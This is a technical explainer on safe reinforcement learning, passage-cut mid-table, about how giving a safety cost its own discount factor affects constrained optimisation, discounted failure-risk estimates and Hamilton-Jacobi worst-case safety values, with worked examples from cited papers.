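# Learning a safety objective with its own discount factor alongside the task reward

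## What does it mean to give a safety objective its own discount?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive, and a number called the discount factor sets how quickly their weight falls. An ordinary agent has one reward and one discount factor. Work on safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal that marks harm, such as a collision or a drained battery, and some of it gives this signal its own discount factor. The agent can then weigh danger over a longer or shorter stretch of the future than it uses for its task.

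### States, values and horizons

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some state (for a robot, its position and speed, for example), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. A policy is stationary if the rule depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history.

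Following a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ The return adds them up, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The value function $V(s)$ is the return to expect, on average, from state $s$ under a given policy.

If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) states this bound for both rewards and costs. The same number serves as the effective horizon, which is roughly how many future steps contribute significantly to the return.

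| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of an event 10 steps ahead | Weight of an event 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The horizon is a rule of thumb, since only about 63 to 65% of the total weight lies inside it. But the rows still differ greatly. A crash 100 steps away has nearly its full weight at a discount of 0.999 and almost none at 0.9.

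Nobody has to simulate the whole future to compute a value, because values at neighbouring states constrain each other. The Bellman equation expresses this:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a robot walks straight towards a staircase, with a cost of 1 for falling down it and a discount of 0.9. One step before the fall, the expected cost is 1. Each step further back multiplies it by 0.9, so it is 0.9 two steps before the fall and 0.81 three steps before.

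In problems of realistic size the agent has to estimate the value function, usually with a neural network, and that learned estimate is the critic. Training turns the Bellman equation into a target. In *BCPPO* (2026), a method for limiting rare large costs, the critic for safety cost $c$ learns to match

$$y_t = c_t + \gamma\,(1-d_t)\,\hat V_c(s_{t+1})$$

where $\hat V_c$ is the critic's own current estimate and $d_t$ is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. After each step, then, training moves the estimate for the old state towards the cost just paid plus the discounted estimate for the new one. A critic for the task works identically, with $r$ in place of $c$.

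### A second signal, with a limit on it

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, whose usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. It takes an ordinary decision process and adds a safety cost $c$ and a cost limit $d$. The agent now has two returns:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_t\Big] \qquad\qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big]$$

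and the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest $J_r$ among those for which $J_c \le d$. The subscript on $\gamma_c$ is the subject here. Delete it, and the task and the danger share a horizon.

Most algorithms handle the limit by putting a price on cost. They maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent improves its policy at the current price. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ if the cost came out above the limit and lowers it, never below zero, if the cost came out under. A designer therefore chooses the limit, and training finds the price. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, go further and learn a multiplier for every state of a simulated highway drive: zero where the car is safe, finite at the boundary, and growing past any threshold where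 no action can satisfy the constraint.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if $\gamma = \gamma_c$, the value of the combined signal is the value of the reward plus the multiplier times the value of the cost. One critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ could then replace separate critics for reward and cost. This doesn't work with unequal discounts, because a unit of cost at step $t$ weighs $\lambda(\gamma_c/\gamma)^t$ relative to a unit of reward at the same step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_c = 0.999$, that weight is about two and a half times as high after 100 steps as at the start. Because the weight changes over time, a stationary policy may no longer be best.

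### Why not subtract a penalty from the reward?

A designer could instead fix a penalty for harm by hand and train on one blended reward, which sometimes works well. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of safety tasks in which the agent acts from images, includes a method of this kind built on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm. On the first level of one task, the method reached almost zero safety cost and the highest reward of any method that respected the safety threshold. But results varied widely across cost multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and finding a good one took slow trial and error. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that a multiplier fixed in advance may produce an unsafe policy or one that never learns the task.

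Blending also loses information. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) gives the example of an investor with two plans. One gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The other gains 20 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. Both have an expected return of 8, so an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them. But if a loss of more than 15 would ruin the investor, the probability of ruin is 0 under the first plan and 0.3 under the second. A second value function, trained on ruin alone, would give these probabilities directly, and a designer could set a limit on them.

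However, the constraint limits only the average cost, so it treats a policy with a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and zero in the rest the same as a policy with a cost of 1 in every run. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, criticize constrained decision processes in general for this and say they are often inappropriate where safety is critical.

### Four separations

A safety objective can be separate from the task objective in several ways, and a method may have some of them without the others. Every constrained decision process uses separate signals, with harm recorded in $c$ and success in $r$. The discounts can also be separate, though having two signals does not require this.

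Methods also differ in how much of the value network the reward and safety objectives share. *BCPPO* keeps one value network for reward and one for cost. In a driving experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the PPO comparison method uses a single value network, built from a vision-language model with three billion parameters, with a small output layer for each reward and each constraint. All of them use a discount of 0.99, so the objectives have separate signals and value estimates but the same horizon.

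The least obvious separation concerns the policy. A value function measures the value of following a particular policy, and the policy that the safety critic evaluates need not be the one that pursues the task. *RECREG* trains a task policy and a backup policy whose only aim is to avoid violations. It allows an action proposed by the task policy if the estimated chance of a violation is low enough, assuming the backup policy takes control from the next step on. Recovery RL, an earlier method, instead uses a critic for the combined policy, which includes both task actions and recovery actions. The two estimates can differ greatly, so a risk estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy it assumes. Approaching a junction at speed is dangerous if the driver intends to carry on but may be harmless if a braking policy is about to take over. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that a critic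 for the combined policy therefore blocks more actions than it needs to.

The idea of giving each prediction its own specification predates its use for safety. In 2011 Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced Horde, an architecture in which an agent learns many value functions in parallel from one stream of experience. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Horde's parts as "demons", each training a general value function, which can be defined for any signal, not only the task reward. In the notation of *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), which develops the architecture for robots, the $i$-th value function has its own sensor reading $r^{(i)}$, policy $\pi^{(i)}$ and time scale $\gamma^{(i)}$. The learning is off-policy, meaning that the robot can behave one way while it learns what would happen if it behaved another way.

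*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, lists a termination function among the components of a general value function, and discounting can be understood as termination. If a prediction stops with probability 1% at each step, the expected undiscounted sum of the signal up to the stop equals its discounted sum at $\gamma = 0.99$. The average run lasts 100 steps, which is the effective horizon. A safety critic with its own discount is a general value function whose signal is harm and whose termination probability is set separately from the task's.

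Li and Czarnecki remark that a general value function makes predictions about its own target policy, and that it is not obvious how a task specification could use them. The safety literature offers one way, which is to set a limit on the predicted cost.

### One discount or two: what recent papers do

Li and Czarnecki's formal definition of a problem with several objectives gives each reward its own discount, but they noted in 2019 that most of the literature assumed the discounts to be equal. That assumption is still usual. Lim and Yoo write a single $\gamma$ for reward and cost, as do *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *TCRL* (2026), *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive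 Penalty* (2025) and *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which limits the cost still to come after every possible history. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains at several discounts but still writes one $\gamma$ for reward and cost. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids the choice by limiting the undiscounted average cost per step.

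Separate symbols for the reward and cost discounts do not establish that their values differ, either. Wachi and colleagues define $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ separately because their survey has to cover the general case. Fischer and colleagues, whose work first appeared at a 2023 conference, write $\gamma_c$ in the cost return but list only $\gamma$ among the elements of the problem, and report no value for either. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas for agents, uses the OmniSafe library with largely default settings. The library has separate fields for the reward and cost discounts, and both are 0.99 in the benchmark.

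Tangri and Calliess use a discount of 0.99 for reward and 1 for cost, so later costs count as much as earlier ones. This is legitimate because their episodes end. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, also uses a cost discount of 1. A good practical reason for this choice is that many safety tasks state their limit as a plain sum over an episode, as Lim and Yoo observe. If a policy incurs a cost of 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps, the plain sum is 25, but the sum discounted at 0.99 is only 2.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted sum with a limit of 20 would judge the policy to be well under the limit when it actually exceeds it.

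A long cost horizon weakens the theoretical safety guarantee. Tangri and Calliess prove an upper bound on how far one training update can push the average cost over its limit, and the bound grows with $\gamma_c/(1-\gamma_c)^2$. At their step-size setting, the bound's multiplying factor is about 13 for a cost discount of 0.9 and about 1,400 for 0.99. Their experiments use a cost discount of 1, for which there is no finite bound, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Every method in their comparison uses the same pair of discounts, so their good safety results are not evidence for this choice of discounts.

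Goodall and Belardinelli do the opposite in one experiment on the Atari game Seaquest. For two comparison methods, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and constrained policy optimization (CPO), they use a discount of 0.9967 for reward and 0.95 for cost, which give horizons of about 300 and 20 steps. One of the game's safety rules requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. At a discount of 0.95, a violation 30 steps away keeps only about a fifth of its weight. Both methods broke the rule far more often than *RECREG* did, at rates of 16.8 and 22.0 per 10,000 against 2.5. The experiment can't show whether the short cost horizon caused this difference, because *RECREG* also planned with a learned model of the game and the experiment did not vary the cost discount by itself.

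## What does a discounted risk estimate say about the chance of failure?

If a safety critic is trained with a signal of 1 at the first failure and 0 otherwise, its output lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability of ever failing when the discount factor is 1. At any lower discount factor, the output understates that probability by an amount that depends on when the failure would come.

### Risk as a value function

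Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, proved the result for a discount of 1. Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The plant's yield is a natural reward, but they think it is inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same return, for example when lives are at stake. Combining the two would also hide the chance of an explosion, just as it would hide the investor's chance of ruin.

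So they mark some states as error states, which end the episode, and define risk as the probability of ever entering one. For a policy $\pi$, a starting state $x$ and a set of error states $\Phi$,

$$\rho^\pi(x) = P(x_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid x_0 = x)$$

An ordinary value function can represent this probability. Geibel and Wysotzki add one extra state at the end of every episode and charge a cost of 1 for the step from an error state into it. All other steps cost nothing. An episode that fails therefore has a total cost of exactly 1, and any other episode has a total of 0. The average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so

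$$\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^i\, c_i\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \gamma_c = 1$$

The agent can learn its risk from experience, without a model of the plant, by the same updates it uses for reward. It keeps two sets of estimates, one for the task with discount $\gamma$ and one for risk with discount 1.

The designer sets a risk limit $\omega$, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises

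$$\xi V^\pi(x) - \rho^\pi(x)$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies the reward instead of the cost, so it works like the inverse of a Lagrange multiplier. Training starts at $\xi = 0$, where the agent learns the policy with the least risk and uses reward only to break ties. If that policy exceeds the risk limit $\omega$, the problem has no solution. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps, lets learning settle after each one, and stops when the risk at some state exceeds $\omega$.

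Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a 6×6 grid with eleven error states along two edges. One goal is right beside the error states and the other is in the far corner. Entering a goal earns 1, and each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The task discount is 0.9, the risk discount is 1 and the risk limit is 0.13. The minimum-risk policy keeps every non-error square within the limit, sometimes by sending the agent to the farther goal to stay away from the edge. Its mean value is 0.442, only about 4% below the 0.46 of the maximum-value policy, which breaks the limit at two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$, with a policy between these two that respected the limit everywhere.

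They warn that learning may oscillate when the task discount factor is lower than the risk discount factor, because their agent considers only stationary policies. In preliminary experiments, the agent oscillated between sensible policies. In the grid, learning stabilised because the learning rate shrank towards zero.

The paper's remedy is to learn with a discounted risk, using the task's own discount, and to use a second, undiscounted estimate of the risk to decide when to stop raising $\xi$. For a finite problem and a fixed $\xi$, learning then provably converges to an optimal policy. In the grid, it led to the same policy as before. But the remedy loses most of the benefit of a separate discount, because the agent no longer weighs danger over a longer horizon than its task. With equal discounts, the weighted objective is equivalent to a fixed penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state,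 or about 1.6 at $\xi = 0.64$. Only the stopping rule still uses the real probability of entering an error state.

Their larger experiment avoids the difficulty, because each run lasts only 16 steps and both discount factors can be 1. The agent controls the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column, and has to keep the outflow near a target while keeping the tank's level within its permitted range. With a permitted violation probability of 0.1, the agent's squared deviation from the target was 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier optimisation method. This comparison favours the agent, which could react to the tank's level while the earlier method fixed its actions in advance. When the agent also had to fix its actions in advance, its squared deviation was 0.062, worse than the earlier method's.

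### What discounting does to the number

Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the first failure. The discounted risk is

$$\rho_{\gamma_c}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma_c^{\tau}\big]$$

where a run that never fails contributes 0. (Geibel and Wysotzki's cost arrives one step after entry into the error state, so a failure one step away has weight $\gamma_c$, not 1 as in the staircase example.) Since $\gamma_c^\tau$ is never more than 1, the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk. It can be far smaller:

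| Safety discount | Failure certain in 50 steps | 0.5% chance of failure at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.331 |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the agent is certain to fail eventually. With a discount of 0.9, even a critic with no estimation error would give a risk estimate of half a percent for a failure that is certain to happen 50 steps later.

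A discounted risk estimate combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) warn in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* that a small value can mean either an unlikely violation or a distant one. Their safety critic uses a discount of 0.9. An engineer would want to respond very differently to a 4.8% chance of crashing on the next step, with no danger afterwards, than to a certain crash about 30 steps from now, but both score about 0.043 at that discount.

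Failures far beyond the effective horizon occur in ordinary problems such as machine maintenance. *Planning or Learning* (2026) covers maintenance of several machines at once, where the bearings typically fail that late. The discounted value of preventing a failure then becomes negligible beside the immediate cost of maintenance. The paper offers this as a plausible heuristic explanation, not a proof, for the poor results of DQN (deep Q-network), a standard learning algorithm. The same experiments suggest that a longer horizon doesn't fully solve the problem, since DQN behaved much the same way at a discount of 0.999, with some variation only at the highest failure cost. That agent used a single discount for everything, so the experiment doesn't show what a separate safety critic would have done.

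### A bound over a limited number of steps

A discounted risk does put a ceiling on the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps $T$. If a run fails at some step $\tau \le T$, then $\gamma_c^\tau \ge \gamma_c^T$, so the run contributes at least $\gamma_c^T$ to the average. Runs that fail later, or never, contribute at least 0. Therefore

$$\rho_{\gamma_c} \ge \gamma_c^T\, P(\tau \le T) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\tau \le T) \le \frac{\rho_{\gamma_c}}{\gamma_c^T}$$

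If the discounted risk is 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.99, the chance of failure is at most 0.083 within 50 steps and at most 0.137 within 100 steps. Beyond about 298 steps, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same risk guarantees nothing beyond 28 steps.

The discounted risk alone can't give a better bound, because a machine that fails at step 100 with probability 0.137, and otherwise never fails, has a discounted risk of 0.05.

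By the same formula, a designer can keep the chance of failure within $T$ steps below $\delta$ by holding the discounted risk below $\delta\gamma_c^T$. For a 5% chance over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.018 at a discount factor of 0.999, which seems workable. At 0.99, the limit is about 0.000002, which a neural network is unlikely to distinguish from zero.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, proved a guarantee for a cost that applies at every unsafe step, not only the first. If the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta\gamma^T$, the policy stays safe up to step $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They state that this guarantee does not cover all time. Their theorem also assumes that a very safe policy exists. For a 5% chance of failure over 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99,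 that policy must stay safe forever with a probability of about 0.9998.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a limit $\delta$ on the chance of any violation in an episode whose steps run from 0 to $T$. They spread this allowance evenly, so that each step charges 1 if the state is unsafe, minus $\delta/(T+1)$ either way. If the expected total is zero or less and there is no discount, the chance of a violation is at most $\delta$. With a discount $\gamma$, the guarantee weakens to $\delta\kappa$, where

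$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}}$$

For an episode as long as the effective horizon, $\kappa$ is about 1.7, so a nominal limit of 5% guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 8.6%. For an episode ten times as long, $\kappa$ is above 2,000 and the limit guarantees nothing. Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint stricter. Mestres and colleagues still found that combining a discount below 1 with a smoothed cost, which encourages the robot to keep away from the boundary of the safe set, worked better in practice. They report the two changes together, so the benefit of discounting alone is unclear.

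### A small chance at every step

The right-hand column of the table deserves a closer look, because many real hazards are like this: nothing terrible is approaching, but each step carries a small chance of disaster. If the chance is $p$ per step, the discounted risk is the same at every step, and it satisfies

$$\rho_{\gamma_c} = \gamma_c\big(p + (1-p)\,\rho_{\gamma_c}\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho_{\gamma_c} = \frac{\gamma_c\, p}{1-\gamma_c(1-p)}$$

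With $p = 0.005$ and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, the discounted risk is about 0.043. Suppose an action mask forbids any action with a discounted risk above 0.05. The mask allows the agent's actions at every step, because the estimate never changes. But the chance of failing within 500 steps is $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or about 92%.

The critic's estimate is accurate for roughly the next ten steps, within which the chance of failure is about 5%. But each check leaves out the risk that the agent has already run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same hazard would score 0.33 and fail the check immediately. A short safety horizon also lets the agent postpone harm instead of preventing it.

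### The discount as a chance that the run continues

The discounted risk is exactly the probability of failing before the run ends if each step ends the run with probability $1-\gamma_c$, as in the termination view of a general value function, and the agent cannot influence this. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this interpretation, and Simsir and colleagues prove it for their critic. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that their discounted safety value is likewise the probability of staying safe until the random end.

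The usefulness of this reading depends on whether runs really end that way. It might fit a delivery robot quite well if its jobs finish at unpredictable times. But at a discount of 0.9, the imaginary run lasts only about ten steps on average. If the real robot walks beside a staircase for 1,000 steps, the estimate gives almost no weight to falls late in the run.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) constrain this kind of survival probability, which they describe as survival averaged over a random horizon, not safety at every moment. The two can differ greatly. For example, a policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has a discounted risk of 0.049 at a discount of 0.99, so it satisfies a 95% survival requirement.

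On this reading, a discount also means little unless the length of a step is known. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant rate per step at which the episode ends. If the steps become ten times shorter, $\lambda$ has to become ten times smaller to describe the same situation. A controller that acts 10 times a second with a discount of 0.99 looks about 10 seconds ahead. At 100 actions a second, it needs a discount of about 0.999 to look equally far ahead.

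Forgetting this can make a system look safer when it isn't. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.5% per step, if the robot acts ten times as often but its safety discount stays at 0.9, the discounted risk falls from 0.043 to about 0.0045, even though the danger per second hasn't changed.

For long-lived equipment, the appropriate discount factor is very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with one step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999998. The paper concludes that values this close to 1 are valid in engineering. Many safety critics use much lower values, between 0.9 and 0.99.

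### Why designers discount anyway

Even if people want an undiscounted risk, one obstacle to learning it is that its Bellman equation may have more than one solution. For a robot that goes round a loop and never fails, the undiscounted equation requires only that the risk at each state equal the risk at the next. Zero everywhere satisfies this, but so does 0.3 everywhere, so a critic that starts at 0.3 everywhere will stay there. With a discount of 0.9, the risk at each state must be 0.9 times the risk at the next, and zero everywhere is the only solution.

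Li and colleagues say they use a discount because their undiscounted equation is generally not a contraction, so repeated updates need not bring different starting guesses together. With a discount, each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_c$. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, less than 0.003% of the initial error remains after a hundred updates, while with $\gamma_c = 0.999$ as much as 90% may remain.

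Undiscounted risk can also be useless for comparing policies. Any constant chance of failure per step, however small, eventually leads to failure with probability 1. A machine that fails once in 200 steps and one that fails once in 200 million steps therefore have the same undiscounted risk if both run forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) defines safety over a finite number of steps for a related reason, which is that random disturbances of unlimited size generally make it impossible to guarantee safety over an infinite horizon. Discounting is another solution, and Geibel and Wysotzki suggest that giving more weight to errors that happen sooner may be more natural for long or endless tasks.

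A discounted estimate also varies less from run to run, because it hardly depends on chance events in the distant future. In the constant-hazard example, the standard deviation of a single run's score is about 0.14 at a discount of 0.9, compared with about 0.27 for a plain record of whether the run failed within 500 steps. But the average falls much further, from 0.92 to 0.043, so the noise is larger relative to the quantity the critic estimates. This weakens the argument for using a short safety horizon to reduce variance.

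Discounting can also make a risk estimate pessimistic. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the chance of reaching a set of safe base states without breaking a constraint on the way. Discounting makes that chance look smaller than it is, so setting a minimum for it errs towards caution. The discounted value is also positive in exactly the states where the undiscounted one is. A designer who has to discount to keep learning stable may do better to estimate the chance of reaching safety than the chance of failing, at least where such base states exist.

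### First-failure estimates in recent work

Simsir and colleagues show how a method can use a discounted risk without treating it as a probability. Their method trains a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Its safety critic estimates what they call first-hit reachability:

$$V_{\text{reach}}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_t + (1-h_t)\,\gamma_c V_{\text{reach}}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

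Here $h_t$ is 1 if the current step incurs any safety cost, and the value after the end of an episode is 0. The factor $(1-h_t)$ drops every term after the first cost, so the result stays between 0 and 1. The safety discount is 0.9, the task discount is 0.99, and episodes last 1,000 steps.

The method subtracts a multiple of this value at the next state from the reward, so the agent is penalised before any cost occurs. A separate multiplier sets the size of the penalty and rises when the average undiscounted cost of recent episodes exceeds a budget of 25. The method never compares the discounted value itself with a limit. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's remedy, it uses a discounted estimate to guide learning and an undiscounted one to check the result.

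A first-hit value ignores how severe a violation is and how many follow it. Simsir and colleagues show that summing this value over a whole run recovers some of this information. For exact values under a fixed policy, the sum is at least the discounted number of future violations and at most $1/(1-\gamma_c/\gamma)$ times that number. With their discounts, this factor is 11. The upper bound requires the safety discount to be lower than the task discount, and it becomes too loose to be useful as the two discounts approach each other.

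The method was tested on ten simulated tasks with six random seeds each. On two navigation tasks, it had higher returns and lower costs than every comparison method. On two of the six locomotion tasks, other methods found better trade-offs. Raising the safety discount by itself, which the Seaquest experiment did not test, made the agent more cautious, especially on a running task called HalfCheetah. That fits the arithmetic above, because a higher discount gives the same distant danger a higher score and so increases the penalty.

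The critic learns from stored experience, some of it collected by older policies, so its risk estimate reflects a mixture of past policies and not exactly the current one. The authors accept this because they use the estimate only to shape the reward, not to certify safety.

Other methods avoid the discounted sum. The safety critic in *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) is the undiscounted probability that a finite episode stays within its cost allowance, while the task return is still discounted. Each state includes the cost so far, because the same position may be safe with most of the allowance left but unsafe with none.

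*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead trains a classifier to predict whether the system will stay safe for the next $H$ steps. The output is easy to interpret but covers nothing beyond step $H$. Training still uses a discount, which gives unsafe examples less weight when the violation is far off. This can bring back some of the optimism, because the classifier will learn to overestimate the chance of safety if distant violations have less weight than safe examples.

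For chatbot conversations, *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) predicts the probability that the first safety failure will come at each of the next $H$ turns, with a final category for a later failure or none at all. The first $H$ probabilities add up to the undiscounted chance of a failure within that window. Because the forecast separates likelihood from timing, it can distinguish a likely failure ten turns away from an unlikely one on the next turn. However, the final category includes both conversations that will fail just after the window and those that will never fail.

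## How does a worst-case safety value use a discount?

A worst-case safety value measures how close the agent will ever come to failing, whereas a discounted risk averages over whether and when a failure happens. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from every obstacle, and its margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1. If it will pass three obstacles at 4, 2.5 and 6 metres, its worst-case value is the smallest margin, 1.5 metres. Years of safe driving afterwards wouldn't raise that value or offset a crash.

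### The smallest margin ahead

Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin at state $x$, negative if the state is unsafe. If a fixed policy leads the agent through states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ with no randomness, the value is

$$V(x_0) = \min_{k \ge 0}\, g(x_k)$$

The sign of the value shows whether the agent will ever fail, and its size shows by how much it will fail or stay clear. The value can be negative long before the margin is. For example, a car that is 30 metres from a wall and needs 50 metres to stop has a margin of 29 but a value of −1, because it can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

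Worst-case safety values come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that usually looks for the best actions against the worst disturbances. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest set in which some policy can keep the system safe forever. The standard solvers work on a grid over all states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and ten need $10^{20}$. This growth is the main reason to learn the value from experience instead.

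The worst-case value has its own Bellman equation. The smallest margin from now on is either the current one or the smallest from the next state $x'$ on:

$$V(x) = \min\{g(x),\, V(x')\}$$

Like the undiscounted risk equation, this one can have many solutions. If a robot circles a loop forever with a margin of 1 at every state, the true value is 1, but a value of 0.5 or −3 everywhere also satisfies the equation, since $\min\{1, 0.5\} = 0.5$ and $\min\{1, -3\} = -3$. A critic that starts at −3 will therefore keep classifying the safe loop as unsafe.

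Starting too high does less harm than starting too low, because real margins eventually correct an optimistic error, while a pessimistic one can sustain itself. A critic that starts at 5 drops to the correct value of 1 after one update. When exact updates start from the margins themselves, each one takes in one more future step, and the estimate approaches the true value from above.

### A discount for a minimum

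The remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\{g(x),\, V(x')\}$$

The discount mixes the current margin with the worst-case value, rather than weighting a sum of costs over time. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends and the score is the current margin. Otherwise, the score is the lower of the current margin and the next state's value. They later combine this safety value with a task value.

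A short calculation shows that repeated updates now converge. Start with two different guesses, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and update both. At any state $x$, the term $(1-\gamma)g(x)$ is the same in both results and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving

$$\gamma\,\big|\min\{g(x), V_1(x')\} - \min\{g(x), V_2(x')\}\big|$$

Capping two numbers at the same level can't move them further apart, so the expression is at most $\gamma\,|V_1(x') - V_2(x')|$, which is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the guesses at any state. Each update therefore multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$. This makes the update a contraction, and repeating it from any guess converges to the same solution.

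The argument still works if the agent picks the best action at each step, because taking a maximum over actions can't widen the gap either. In the loop, the equation becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V$ for any $V$ up to 1, and its only solution is the correct value, $V = 1$.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on the same property. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative equation with a tighter contraction, which can make learning converge faster.

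Convergence to a single answer is only useful if the answer is nearly right. Write $V_\gamma$ for the discounted solution and $V$ for the true worst-case value. Suppose the smallest margin comes $n$ steps ahead and no margin exceeds $G$. Then

$$V \;\le\; V_\gamma \;\le\; V + (1-\gamma^n)(G - V)$$

The left side holds because the discount only mixes in the present margin, which is never below the worst one. The right side follows from replacing $\min\{g, V'\}$ with $V'$, which is at least as large, and unrolling the equation for $n$ steps. The margins before the worst state get a total weight of $1-\gamma^n$, and none of them exceeds $G$. The remaining weight $\gamma^n$ goes to the value at the worst state, and that value is no higher than the margin there.

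As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\gamma^n$ does too, and the discounted value approaches the true value. The inequality also shows that an exact discounted value never marks a safe state as doomed, but may mark a doomed state as safe.

### The doomed state that looks safe

Suppose the margin is +1 at every step until a certain failure, where it is −1. The true value is −1 all the way. At the failure itself the discounted value is also −1, and each step back from there gives $V_n = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{n-1}$. Therefore, $n$ steps before the failure,

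$$V_n = 1 - 2\gamma^n$$

The safety value $n$ steps before the failure is negative while $\gamma^n$ is above one half. With a discount of 0.9, the value is −0.06 six steps before the failure and +0.04 seven steps before it, so the critic signals danger only in the last six steps. With a discount of 0.99, the doomed state looks safe 69 or more steps before the failure.

The depth of the violation matters as well as the discount. If the margin at failure is $-b$, the value is $1 - (1+b)\gamma^n$. The number of steps before failure from which the doomed state looks safe is then:

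| Discount factor | Margin at failure −0.1 | Margin at failure −1 | Margin at failure −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
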